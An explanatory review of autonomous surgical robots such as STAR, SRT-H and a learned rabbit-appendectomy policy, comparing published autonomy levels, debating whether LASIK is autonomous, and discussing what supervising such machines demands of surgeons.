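*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists other difficulties: breathing, the contractions that push food along the gut, differences between patients, and organs that resemble one another. It compares anatomy to a road and the surgical instrument to a car. Most research on autonomous surgery has focused on the instrument, although the anatomy causes most of the difficulty.

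### How STAR sewed bowel in pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) is the best-known attempt to plan around moving tissue. It joins two cut ends of bowel with a ring of stitches. An early version worked on bowel that surgeons had lifted out of the animal and held still. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues moved the operation inside the abdomen, working through small openings in the skin.

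A surgeon first cut the bowel, hung the two ends from the abdominal wall with threads and put fluorescent markers on the corners. One robotic arm carried a motorised sewing tool and the other a camera system that could follow the markers and measure the tissue's surface in three dimensions. The robot then worked through a cycle:

1. A neural network watched the markers and detected the pause at the end of a breath. The cameras measured the bowel during this pause.
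2. Software proposed two sets of stitches. Both had a spacing of three millimetres, and one added extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. The software also predicted whether the tool would collide with the tissue.
3. The operator chose a plan and approved it.
4. The robot placed one stitch, waited while a human assistant cleared the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
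5. The cameras checked the markers again. If any had moved more than three millimetres, the robot recommended a new plan, which the operator again had to approve. Otherwise it went on to the next stitch.

The robot also had to arrive at the right moment. If a breath takes T seconds and the tool is a distance d away and moves at speed v, the tool has to set off at

nT − d/v

so that it reaches the tissue at the end of the nth breath. For example, a tool 30 millimetres away that moves at 10 millimetres a second has to start three seconds before the pause. The bowel then stayed still for 1.14 seconds, and the needle needed half a second to pass through it.

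Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel, which a motor moved to imitate breathing. STAR placed 98 of 118 stitches (83 per cent) correctly at the first attempt. For the other 20, the operator shifted the tool and repeated the stitch. Surgeons needed more second attempts than STAR, both with hand-held keyhole instruments and with the da Vinci. With the da Vinci, however, they averaged 32 minutes, compared with 55 for STAR.

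STAR's stitches were also more evenly spaced relative to their average spacing, with a spread of 26 per cent of the average, against 41 per cent for surgeons using the da Vinci. In millimetres, though, STAR's spread was larger (0.80 against 0.65), because the surgeons placed their stitches about twice as close together. If leaks start at the widest gaps, the surgeons' close stitches might have held just as well, although STAR's deeper bites of tissue may help make up for its wider gaps.

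STAR needed more help in live animals than on artificial bowel. In four pigs, it placed 57 of 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt, or 66 per cent, compared with 83 per cent on artificial bowel. A person adjusted the other 29 stitches by an average of 3.9 millimetres, more than the planned distance between two stitches. Some of the bowel had swollen and no longer fitted into the tool's jaw, and the tool bent as it pressed against the opening in the abdomen. For safety, the operator also had to fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve the firing of the needle.

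All four pigs survived the planned week. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons in making a join that doesn't leak, but the evidence is thin. Under pressure testing, two of the healed joins held to the test's limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch, and the other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. The only join made by hand for comparison, in a fifth pig, reached the limit. One comparison animal is too few to tell whether the two weak joins were due to chance.

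Despite its name, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) mostly executed plans under human supervision. Unlike a knee robot, it generated its plans during the operation and detected when they were out of date, but a person selected each plan before the robot followed it.

### SRT-H and the gallbladder

Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University worked on STAR and then on a robot that picks its own next step. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the later robot on part of a gallbladder removal. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon closes two small tubes, a duct and an artery, with metal clips and cuts each one between its clips. Clipping or cutting the wrong tube can seriously injure the patient.

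SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) controls a da Vinci robot with two learned policies, comparable to the one in ArthroCut, and works without a hand-written plan of the operation or markers on the tissue. The high-level policy uses recent images from the camera inside the body to produce a written instruction for the next step, such as "grab gallbladder", a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a yes-or-no flag. The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is on and the instruction if it is off. It combines this sentence with views from the main camera and two cameras on the robot's wrists to generate about two seconds of movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy issues a new instruction every three seconds.

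Both policies learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* describes the training data, which contain more than 18,000 short demonstrations of people steering the robot through 17 steps on 34 pig gallbladders. The people also deliberately put the robot in bad positions, for instance with the gripper beside the tissue instead of around it, and then showed how to recover. Perfect demonstrations alone would give the robot no example to follow after an error.

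Recovery matters because errors add up over a long task. If each of 17 steps succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the robot had no second chance, it would complete the whole sequence in only

0.97¹⁷ = 60 per cent

of attempts. The high-level policy did in fact predict the next step with 97 per cent accuracy, but a wrong instruction lasts only until the next one replaces it. The policy was right 95 per cent of the time about whether a correction was necessary, and 70 per cent of the time about which of 18 corrections to make. Even the last figure may be good enough if a wrong movement is small and the robot can try again.

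Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders that were not used in its training, and it completed all 17 steps on each. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows some of its self-corrections. In one, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to one of them. In others, the robot corrects itself after the clip applier overshoots its target or the gripper misses the gallbladder. The robot also still worked when the researchers changed its starting position and added a blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

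With only eight cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 31 per cent. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. People loaded the clips and changed the tools whenever the robot paused.

The largest limitation is that the gallbladders were outside the body, so nothing bled or moved with breathing, and no neighbouring organs blocked the view. The robot also did not expose the tubes or detach the gallbladder from the liver. Krieger told The Robot Report that STAR was like a robot driving along a mapped route, while SRT-H was like one that could "navigate any road, in any condition". The comparison slightly understates the abilities of STAR, which did replan when the bowel moved, and greatly overstates those of SRT-H, which had been tested in only one kind of setting. On Science Friday,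 Krieger still described a role for the surgeon as the robot's supervisor.

SRT-H fits the definition of autonomous surgery within its 17 steps, because nobody told it which step came next or approved its movements. Kim and colleagues use the more modest term "step-level autonomy".

### Teaching robots with less robot data

Both of SRT-H's policies needed thousands of recordings that pair camera images with the robot's exact movements. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SurgVIL* that such recordings are scarce outside the laboratory because regulations and robot manufacturers often restrict access to the movement data. Researchers can collect as many as they like on plastic models, but a policy trained only on those models may fail on real tissue.

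Chen and colleagues therefore added ordinary surgical videos to the training. Software estimated the instruments' movements from the videos, with typical position errors of 6.3 millimetres for a needle holder and 9.5 for scissors. Although those errors would be unacceptable in an operation, the policies did substantially better on animal tissue when they learned from both the videos and the accurate recordings on plastic. They evidently learned what tissue looks like from the videos and how to move from the recordings.

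Another approach separates deciding where to act from deciding how. Song, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SurgAM*, trained a network to mark the parts of an image suitable for clipping, suction or pulling tissue aside. A surgeon could in principle check such a map before the robot moves, which is harder with a system that turns images directly into movements. The maps are still rough. On average, the centre of the predicted area was about 10 per cent of the image's diagonal away from the centre the researchers had marked, which would be a centimetre in a view measuring 100 millimetres from corner to corner. The maps were still good enough to guide a robot on realistic models of a lung and a prostate.

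### Learned policies in live animals

Researchers have now tested some policies on living tissue. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) shows a robot doing an assistant's job, which involves no cutting. The robot reaches for a pig's bowel, grasps it and stretches it while a surgeon works beside it with another instrument.

In September 2026, a team in Seoul reported using a learned policy to remove the appendix from live rabbits (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The policy controlled two general-purpose robotic arms and an instrument that cuts with electric current. The team believes no learned policy had activated such an instrument in a live animal before.

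A surgeon gave the demonstrations without the robot, using ordinary hand-held instruments with a small sensor unit on each shaft. An instrument that enters the body through a fixed opening can only tilt in two directions, turn about its own axis and slide in or out, so a few cheap sensors can record most of what it does. Another sensor on the handle recorded the jaws opening and closing.

The timing of the sensors was critical. In the first version, the depth reading arrived about a third of a second later than the angles. If the instrument slides at 20 millimetres a second, this delay puts the recorded depth about 6.5 millimetres behind the recorded angle. In a simulator, a policy trained on the uncorrected data lifted the appendix successfully in 19 per cent of attempts. After Yee and colleagues shifted each sensor's data to correct for its own delay, the rate rose to 81 per cent.

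However, the uncorrected policy had scored slightly better on the usual test, which compares a policy's predicted movements with the surgeon's in recordings not used to train it. Among other versions of the policy, those that scored best were the most likely to push dangerously hard against the tissue or the opening. A good score on recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy will operate safely, because in a real operation each movement changes the conditions for the next one.

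For the live operations, Yee and colleagues trained the policy on 849 demonstrations from four rabbits, totaling a little over two hours. Each rabbit has only one appendix to remove, so in most demonstrations the surgeon rehearsed the cut and pressed the pedal with the current off. The team then used the policy on four other rabbits in a single day.

In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. The policy moved both arms and requested the current for the cut, but the surgeon pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the operation had reached (approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting). The surgeon could take back control at any moment. Among other conditions, the current flowed only if the jaws were closed, the policy had requested it twice in a row and the operator's safety switch allowed it.

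The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, taking 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth, the handover left one arm's joints in an awkward position, so the control software stopped that arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation without visible abnormalities.

Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate between about 19 and 99 per cent. This is still the most demanding live-animal test described here, because the policy carried out the central part of an operation, including an irreversible cut, without anyone correcting its movements. When STAR operated on pigs, a person had to correct a third of the stitches.

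But the rabbit policy made fewer decisions than SRT-H did. Yee and colleagues had intended a second network to recognise the surgical phase from the video, but during the live operations its output agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 per cent of the time, about as often as a random choice among four phases would. If the policy had relied on that output, the robot might have tried to cut before lifting the appendix. The surgeon therefore chose each phase while the policy determined how to carry it out, and Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy.

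They also found that training the policy first on dead rabbits improved its predictions when they had only a quarter of the live demonstrations, but made almost no difference with half or all of them. SRT-H may likewise need many demonstrations in living animals to repeat its success there.

### Humanoid robots and the absent surgeon

On 8 July 2026, *Nature* published an experiment in which surgeons remotely controlled humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs. Four days later, the New York Sun covered the experiment in an article titled *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), which mentioned the remote control in the line under the headline.

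The surgeons steered every movement from a console beside the operating table, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two operations, one by a team of humans and a robot and the other by two robots working together. Two of the surgeons, Garth Jacobsen and Ryan Broderick, co-wrote the study, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

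This was robot-assisted surgery by teleoperation, as with the da Vinci. The new part was the machine, a humanoid robot that anyone can buy, and the researchers wanted to know whether it is precise and safe enough to hold surgical instruments. It made no more surgical decisions than a da Vinci does, though its head and two arms perhaps make it easier to imagine that it is doing the thinking.

A surgeon's distance from the patient and a machine's autonomy can vary independently. The surgeon in Guangzhou injected an eye in Urumqi from 4,000 kilometres away, using a robot with no autonomy. The surgeon in Seoul was in the same room as the rabbits while the policy made the cut. If the connection breaks, a teleoperated robot receives no more commands and can simply stop, but an autonomous robot can carry on without its supervisor unless its designers have made it stop.

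Michael Yip, who works on the humanoids in San Diego, argues in Healthcare in Europe's *Robot-human and robot-robot setups* that "remotely operated and autonomous humanoid robots" could bring surgery to patients who would otherwise go without. A remotely operated robot lets a surgeon operate at a remote hospital, but it still occupies that surgeon for the whole operation. Only a more autonomous robot could ease the shortage of surgeons that Yip describes, and the experiment in pigs did not test autonomy. The researchers plan more cautious next steps, in which the humanoids would first assist during operations and later perform them with a surgeon at the controls.

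## Where the classification schemes draw the line

SRT-H and the rabbit policy are experiments, whereas most robots that American hospitals can buy leave every movement of the tool to the surgeon. This is the main finding of Lee and colleagues, who screened 37,981 FDA records to identify the 49 robots mentioned at the beginning and assigned each a level of autonomy. They put 42 (86 per cent) at Level 1 (robot assistance), four at Level 2 (task autonomy) and three at Level 3 (conditional autonomy). None reached Level 4 or 5.

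The four robots at Level 2 do different work. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. CorPath GRX helps steer wires through blood vessels. Senhance is a keyhole-surgery robot whose camera can move automatically, and TMINI is the handheld knee tool with a motorised tip. Level 3 contains TSolution One, Mona Lisa and ARTAS iX. Mona Lisa proposes a plan for prostate biopsies and positions the needle guide, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles.

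Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but the clearance dates only partly support this. Three of the four Level 2 robots got their first clearance in 2017 or later. The FDA first cleared two of the three Level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015, so no new robot had joined that level in the eight years before the search ended in December 2023.

Nobody appears to have published a newer count. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, from August 2026, and *The robotic PIANO*, from October, still use figures that end in 2023. An update would have to classify at least the mBôs, which the FDA cleared in March 2025, and the latest version of ROSA.

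### One behaviour, several levels

Lee and colleagues place TSolution One at Level 3 because, they say, its software designs a plan for the particular patient, which the robot then carries out. Level 2 would arguably fit better, since the surgeon places the virtual implants and the software only works out the cutter's path. The definition of Level 3 also requires the robot to keep monitoring the operation and update its plan. TSolution One can detect that the bone has moved, but it then stops and needs a new registration.

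TMINI is at Level 2 because it automatically corrects for the movement of the surgeon's hand. Yet the surgeon holds the tool throughout, and Lee and colleagues define Level 2 as work that doesn't need the surgeon's continuous control. They put tremor filtering, which also corrects the hand automatically, at Level 1. TMINI steers its tip towards a planned position, whereas a tremor filter has no target, and that difference could justify the higher level. But the Mako's arm also turns the saw into the planned plane by itself before the cut, so by the same reasoning it belongs at Level 2 too.

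Lee and colleagues do not list the Mako among their seven robots at Levels 2 and 3. It is presumably one of their 42 at Level 1, because its knee software received a 510(k) clearance under a 2019 number, within the period of their search, according to Innolitics' *Mako Total Hip Application, Mako Total Knee Application*. Attanasio and colleagues place the Mako at Level 1, as a robot that constrains the surgeon's movements.

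The disagreement is widest over robots that remove bone by themselves along an approved plan. Lee and colleagues assign Level 3 to TSolution One. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns Level 2 to dental robots that drill the jaw in much the same way. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, assign Level 4 to active bone-milling robots. Levels also vary within a single timeline in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, which puts ROBODOC at Level 0 in 1992 and Level 2 in 2000, and its renamed successor at Level 3.

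Disagreements at the bottom of the scale matter less. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0 instead of Level 1, probably because versions of the scale classify teleoperation differently. The disagreement over CorPath is harder to explain. Attanasio and colleagues treat its automatic rotation of the wire as assistance, at Level 1, while Lee and colleagues count its automated movements as Level 2.

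### "Not actually a robot"

The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices". Its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* explains that such a device is "not actually a robot" because it can't operate without direct human control. Lee and colleagues take this usage to mean that no cleared system has any autonomy, and they object that the growth of automated planning and cutting has made the usage outdated.

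They probably read too much into the FDA's explanation, which concerns keyhole surgery, with a console for the surgeon and a cart of mechanical arms at the bedside. It describes the da Vinci well. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate category for robots that prepare bone, and its definition includes carrying out surgical movements with robotically controlled tools "under user supervision". TSolution One belongs to this category, according to Innolitics' *OJP · Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System*. The FDA's classification therefore covers supervised execution, even though its general explanation for patients doesn't mention it.

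These categories are a poor guide to autonomy, however. The FDA filed TMINI under "stereotaxic guidance", a category for devices that guide an instrument into position, and Innolitics shows the mBôs there too. The category covers 405 clearances, according to *Orthopedic Stereotaxic Instrument* in the device database beudamed, and includes plain navigation instruments, so the listing is weak evidence of whether the mBôs moves the saw itself or only positions it for the surgeon.

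The FDA also called Senhance "not actually a robot," while Lee and colleagues rated it Level 2, and both can be right. The surgeon moves the instruments from a console, as with the da Vinci, but the camera can follow the surgeon's gaze automatically. Lee and colleagues rate each robot by its most autonomous capability, so a camera function can raise the whole system above Level 1.

A panel of surgeons and other specialists tried to settle the vocabulary in *AIONS Consensus Conference on Definitions of Artificial Intelligence Surgery, Surgomics and Robotics* (2026). The panel reserved "robotic surgery" for Levels 2 to 5 and tied "robot-assisted surgery" mainly to Level 1. The definition of robotic surgery passed with 25 of 30 votes, just above the required 80 per cent. Under these definitions, an operation with the da Vinci is robot-assisted but not robotic. The panel also decided that a robot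 must be capable of some autonomy but that a surgical robot may be entirely under the operator's control, so a machine can be a surgical robot without being a robot if the definitions are taken literally.

### Is LASIK autonomous?

LASIK is a good test case because the laser performs the irreversible part of the operation by itself, but follows a plan that the surgeon has approved. The count by Lee and colleagues doesn't settle how to classify it, because their search was very unlikely to find a LASIK laser. They searched the FDA's databases for the 510(k) and De Novo routes, but LASIK lasers reach the market through the third route, PMA. They also searched a general register of devices, but only for entries with a word beginning "robot", which a laser's entry probably wouldn't contain.

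Their definition would probably have excluded a laser even if they had found one, because it required a computer-controlled mechanism that moves an instrument, and either an incision in the skin or entry through a natural opening. It also excluded robots for radiation treatment, which Gumbs and colleagues cite as an example of Level 4.

The choice of databases also weakens the finding that no robot has reached Level 4 or 5. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that such robots would need PMA. If so, a search that relies mainly on 510(k) and De Novo records would miss many of the robots most likely to be at those levels.

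Gumbs and colleagues argue that LASIK is autonomous, and put it at Level 4, because a machine changes the tissue while the surgeon only supervises. They concede that this autonomy is "programmed rather than learned", but don't think that matters.

In *Reimagining partial thickness keratoplasty*, Wang, Opfermann and colleagues (2024), who built a robot that guides a needle into the cornea by itself, agree that LASIK is an autonomous system already in clinical use. But they also call the Mako autonomous, although a surgeon pushes its saw. They evidently use the word for almost any robot that works from a computed plan.

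Speed gives the autonomous view its best support. Ophthalmology Management's *Doctor meet your robot assistant* puts a talented surgeon's reaction time at 200 milliseconds. A laser firing 500 pulses a second delivers

500 × 0.2 = 100 pulses

in that time, or about 2 per cent of a treatment of 5,000 pulses. The surgeon can therefore stop the treatment fairly early after noticing a problem, but can't aim a single pulse. During the ablation, nobody except the machine could be steering.

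The same article nevertheless takes the opposite view of LASIK. It calls the lasers "semi-automated" and the surgery robot-assisted, because the surgeon decides whether to treat the patient and how strong the correction should be. It isn't quite consistent, since it later gives laser-assisted cataract surgery as an example of automated surgery, although there too the surgeon confirms a plan and positions the eye, and the laser does the cutting. Healio's *Safer procedures less surgeon stress possible with robot-assisted cataract surgery* (2024) has nearly the same text, so the two articles count as one opinion.

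Attanasio and colleagues' distinction between automatic and autonomous machines supports the surgeon's side more firmly, because the laser does not select a different correction when the eye moves.

Both sides agree on what the laser does but disagree about which function should determine its classification. The view that it is automatic rather than autonomous seems right. The laser's speed shows that the machine has taken over execution completely, but not that it decides anything. People don't call an ordinary power saw autonomous, even though its blade also moves back and forth faster than any hand could guide it.

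Machine execution alone does not justify a Level 4 rating. The machine carries out the work at Levels 2, 3 and 4, but it picks the plan only at Level 4.

AquaBeam is the closest comparison to a LASIK laser. The surgeon outlines the prostate tissue on an ultrasound scan, and the water jet removes it. Attanasio and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both put this at Level 2. A LASIK laser working from a prescription that the surgeon typed in divides the work the same way. With ray tracing, the software also proposes how much to correct, which is part of Level 3. A clinic could therefore move its laser partway to Level 3 by connecting a new measuring instrument, without changing how the laser fires.

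### A test based on sensors

Gumbs, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *White paper*, proposed another way to separate automatic from autonomous actions. In their view, an automatic device uses no sensors, while an autonomous one adapts to incoming data without human control. One surgical stapler fires when the surgeon activates it, so they call it automatic. Another has sensors that keep it from firing if the tissue is too thick or too thin, and they put it at Level 2.

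By this test, an eye tracker is enough to make LASIK autonomous. In the small trial that compared treatments with the tracker on and off, the same laser would have been autonomous for the 25 patients treated with the tracker on and automatic for the 25 treated with it off. The test therefore gives a lot of weight to a camera that only keeps the surgeon's plan in the right place on the eye.

The *White paper* has an odder rule for instruments that seal blood vessels, which are at Level 2 if they have a single setting and Level 3 if they offer the surgeon several. A manufacturer could therefore raise a device's level by adding settings. The definitions came from a journal's editorial board, and only 17 of its 60 members completed the survey, so they are better read as a proposal than as the profession's settled view.

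### Six systems against the four functions

The table divides up the work of six systems by function, and the last column gives a level or description from the literature.

| System | Generates options | Selects one | Executes it | Monitors | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mako | Specialist and software draft the plan; surgeon revises it | Surgeon | Surgeon pushes the saw; arm aligns and confines it | System tracks the bones; surgeon watches the soft tissue | 1 (Attanasio and colleagues) |
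| TSolution One | Surgeon places the implants; software computes the path | Surgeon | Robot | Robot detects bone movement; surgeon watches the soft tissue | 3 (Lee and colleagues) |
| mBôs, cleared version | Planning software, probably with the surgeon | Probably the surgeon | Unclear | Infrared tracker and surgeon | None found |
| LASIK | Surgeon and patient measure the error; software computes the pulses | Surgeon | Laser | Eye tracker redirects or halts the beam; surgeon can stop it | 4 (Gumbs and colleagues) |
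| Symani | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through handles that scale the movement | Surgeon | 0 or 1, as for other teleoperated robots |
| SRT-H | Robot | Robot | Robot; people change its tools | Robot corrects its own errors; researchers watch | "Step-level autonomy" (Kim and colleagues) |

The gap in the mBôs row is the most important one. Innolitics reproduces a summary that describes an arm with a built-in saw, an optical tracker, protective stops and a foot pedal. A motor may drive the saw forward for as long as the surgeon presses the pedal, which would resemble TSolution One. But the pedal could equally switch on a saw that the surgeon pushes, which would resemble the Mako.

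TSolution One and LASIK have almost identical rows in the table, so it is hard to find a difference in autonomy in how the two procedures are done, even though their published levels are 3 and 4.

### What a single level leaves out

The surgeon, the machine or both together can perform each of the four functions, which allows

3⁴ = 81

combinations. Many of them make no practical sense, but six levels are still too few for the rest. The latest ROSA can generate a plan from the surgeon's preferences, like a Level 3 robot, while its arm merely holds a cutting guide, as at Level 1. If a reviewer rates it by its most autonomous capability, it could end up beside TSolution One, although the surgeon still does all the sawing.

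Robots at the same level can also differ in what they do to the patient. AquaBeam and Senhance are both at Level 2, but AquaBeam removes tissue by itself and Senhance moves a camera.

SRT-H fits the scale worst. Within its 17 steps, it performs all four functions without anyone approving its choices, as a Level 5 system would. But Level 5 also requires handling a whole operation, including the planning beforehand and anything that goes wrong, and SRT-H only clipped and cut two tubes on gallbladders outside the body. Gumbs and colleagues say a pacemaker works at Level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years without a clinician. That would rank the pacemaker above SRT-H, although its task is far narrower.

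Nagy and Haidegger try to fix this by adding two more scales, each from 1 to 5. One rates the surroundings, from simple training models to living tissue that moves and changes shape. The other rates the task, from moving pegs in a training exercise to stopping sudden bleeding. Surgery on a gallbladder on a bench would score about 4 for surroundings, and the same surgery in a breathing patient would score 5. Three scores describe SRT-H much better than one because they separate its independence from the easier conditions in which it worked, but they still don't show which functions the machine performs.

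### Are levels still useful to regulators?

Lee and colleagues accept that a level does not measure risk, but they defend levels as a common starting point from which regulators and surgical societies could set standards. They worry about "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes, each judged against an earlier device, eventually produces a very different machine. A regulator could recognise this creep when a device moves from Level 1 to Level 2. Gumbs and colleagues go further and argue that an operating room is safe only when someone has named, evaluated and governed the level of every tool in it.

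There is some evidence that robots classified at higher levels of autonomy face closer examination, as one would hope. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for 13 of the 42 robots at Level 1 (31 per cent) and for six of the seven at higher levels, though seven robots are too few to prove much.

A level is therefore useful as a rough warning, but much less suitable as a legal threshold. If a regulator required a clinical trial for every robot at Level 3 or above, TSolution One would need one under the rating by Lee and colleagues, but not under the rating that dental researchers give to similar robots. LASIK would need a trial if it were rated Level 4, but not if it were rated Level 2. Companies would also have a reason to argue for a low level with the regulator and claim a high one in their advertising. Lee and colleagues found three robots, including CORI, whose makers advertised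 AI features that the FDA summaries did not mention.

Before anyone bases rules on the levels of autonomy, several people should rate the same robots independently and publish how often they agree. Gumbs and colleagues say their separate scale for operating rooms needs this kind of test. The levels of autonomy need it at least as much, because robots that cut bone to an approved plan have been rated at levels 2, 3 and 4.

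Regulators can use levels and functions together. Wang and colleagues place their proposed AI assistant for endoscopic surgery at Levels 2 to 3, then state who performs each of the four functions. *The robotic PIANO* recommends also stating, for each automated function, the conditions it needs, how it can fail, how it hands over control and who is accountable for supervising it.

For TSolution One, such a statement would include a clamped leg and a valid registration. It would also include warnings that the robot can't recognise a tendon in its path, and that a surgeon who takes over after milling starts must finish a partly shaped bone by other means. A regulator could test each of these points regardless of the robot's level.

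## What supervision requires of the surgeon

A surgeon who supervises a machine has to approve its plan, notice when something goes wrong, decide whether it matters, stop the machine and, if necessary, finish the operation by hand. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this kind of work supervisory control and divided it into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result.

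In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask the person to check the machine and take over when it fails. The person gets less practice but needs more skill, because the remaining cases are the hard ones. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, and much of the later evidence comes from aviation and laboratory experiments rather than operating rooms.

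### Approving the plan

To judge a knee plan, the surgeon has to see the landmarks on the scan as well as the finished picture of the implant, and know how far a misplaced landmark would tilt the cuts. For LASIK, the surgeon needs to see the original prescription next to the numbers in the laser's computer and know which notation each uses. Both checks happen before the procedure starts, so the surgeon can take as long as they require.

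A robot that replans as it works gives the surgeon less time to check each plan. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot from Krieger's laboratory that cuts tumours out of jelly-like models of patients' kidneys. As the robot cuts, a neural network uses the visible surface to estimate where the tumour now lies. Software then draws up a new plan, which a person checks before the robot continues. The robot removed eight tumours in 77 cuts, about ten per tumour, and never cut into one. In the later stages, however, healthy tissue can hide the tumour from the supervisor too, who must then largely trust the network's estimate when approving the plan.

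People often accept a machine's proposal despite evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

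Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

The effect in an operating room may well be smaller. Correct suggestions probably raised the radiologists' scores, so wrong ones likely reduced accuracy, compared with reading unaided, by less than these figures imply. The experiment also used far more wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate. Still, a surgeon approving a computed plan does much the same thing as these radiologists, and may check the plan less closely if such plans are usually right.

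One remedy is for surgeons to make their own estimate before looking at the machine's. LASIK surgeons already have one in the manifest refraction, but knee surgeons usually see the software's initial implant position before working out their own.

### Noticing a fault

The screen in a Mako operation shows only bone. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Dretakis and Koutserimpas, 2024) therefore strongly recommends that the surgeon watch the screen and the wound at the same time.

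The surgeon also has to know that the picture is accurate only if the tracking arrays stay in place. Dretakis and Koutserimpas always touch the checkpoints again before sawing, in case an array has moved. If an array comes loose before the first cut, the surgeon can fix it firmly and repeat the registration. If it comes loose after some of the cuts, the remaining ones will be less accurate, and Dretakis and Koutserimpas can only suggest trying to put the array back where it was.

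Noticing a fault also takes sustained attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises the usual definition of complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with worse performance as a result. Complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is very reliable. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task manually.

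Reliability may have this effect because looking away rarely has consequences. If a machine has a visible fault once in 500 operations (an illustrative figure), a surgeon who does 200 operations a year will see one about every two and a half years.

Bainbridge noted that people watching a display on which little happens lose attention after about half an hour. A LASIK ablation takes about ten seconds, so attention hardly has time to fade during one treatment, although a surgeon may do many in a day. When a robot mills both bones of a knee, the surgeon has to watch for longer and has less to do.

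Some evidence comes from operating rooms, but it mostly concerns teleoperation. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons can become so absorbed in the console that they block out the rest of the room. This is almost the opposite of complacency, because the surgeon is concentrating hard on one place. Surgeons at the console also can't clearly see the patient, the team or the robot's arms, which sometimes hit each other or the assistant. Members of the bedside team may stop paying attention because they have less to do when the surgeon controls more of the instruments.

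Research on more autonomous robotic assistants has often ignored the person supervising them. For their review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) read 96 papers in full and excluded 41 because they did not report on human factors. None of the 32 studies they kept had tested a robot on a living patient. Many found that a robot that moved the camera or suctioned blood reduced the surgeon's workload. A lighter workload could free the surgeon's attention for supervision or let it wander, and measuring workload alone can't show which happens.

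*The digital scalpel*, a commentary on AI in surgery, argues that surgeons will become complacent as these systems improve. It relies on research from aviation, nuclear power and process control. The concern is reasonable, but nobody appears to have measured how often surgeons miss faults in a robot that cuts by itself.

### Deciding whether to step in

When surgeons notice something odd, they have to decide whether the machine is failing or correcting itself, which requires knowing how it normally behaves.

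*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) tested how people decide when to take over from a robot, in a setting outside surgery. Participants watched a robot navigate four maps and could take over when it failed. Novices waited for clear signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall. People who knew the robot better tended to give it more time to solve the problem itself. Experience accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in when people stepped in (partial eta squared 0.10), and the situation for about 31 per cent.

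Experienced supervisors therefore don't necessarily intervene sooner. Waiting makes sense with a robot like SRT-H, which often recovers after missing its target, but it is riskier with a cutter moving towards a tendon.

How safely the surgeon can stop also matters. A LASIK laser can resume after a pause, so it makes sense for the surgeon to lift their foot off the pedal at the first doubt. Because the surgeon has only ten seconds, it also helps to decide beforehand what would justify stopping. But if a robotic arm is clamping a bleeding vessel, removing the arm too early could be worse than the original problem.

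### A quarter of a second

A person takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a simple signal they expect. In that time, a laser firing 500 pulses a second delivers another 125 pulses. If a treatment for four dioptres of myopia spreads the correction evenly over 5,000 pulses, those 125 pulses correct 0.1 dioptres.

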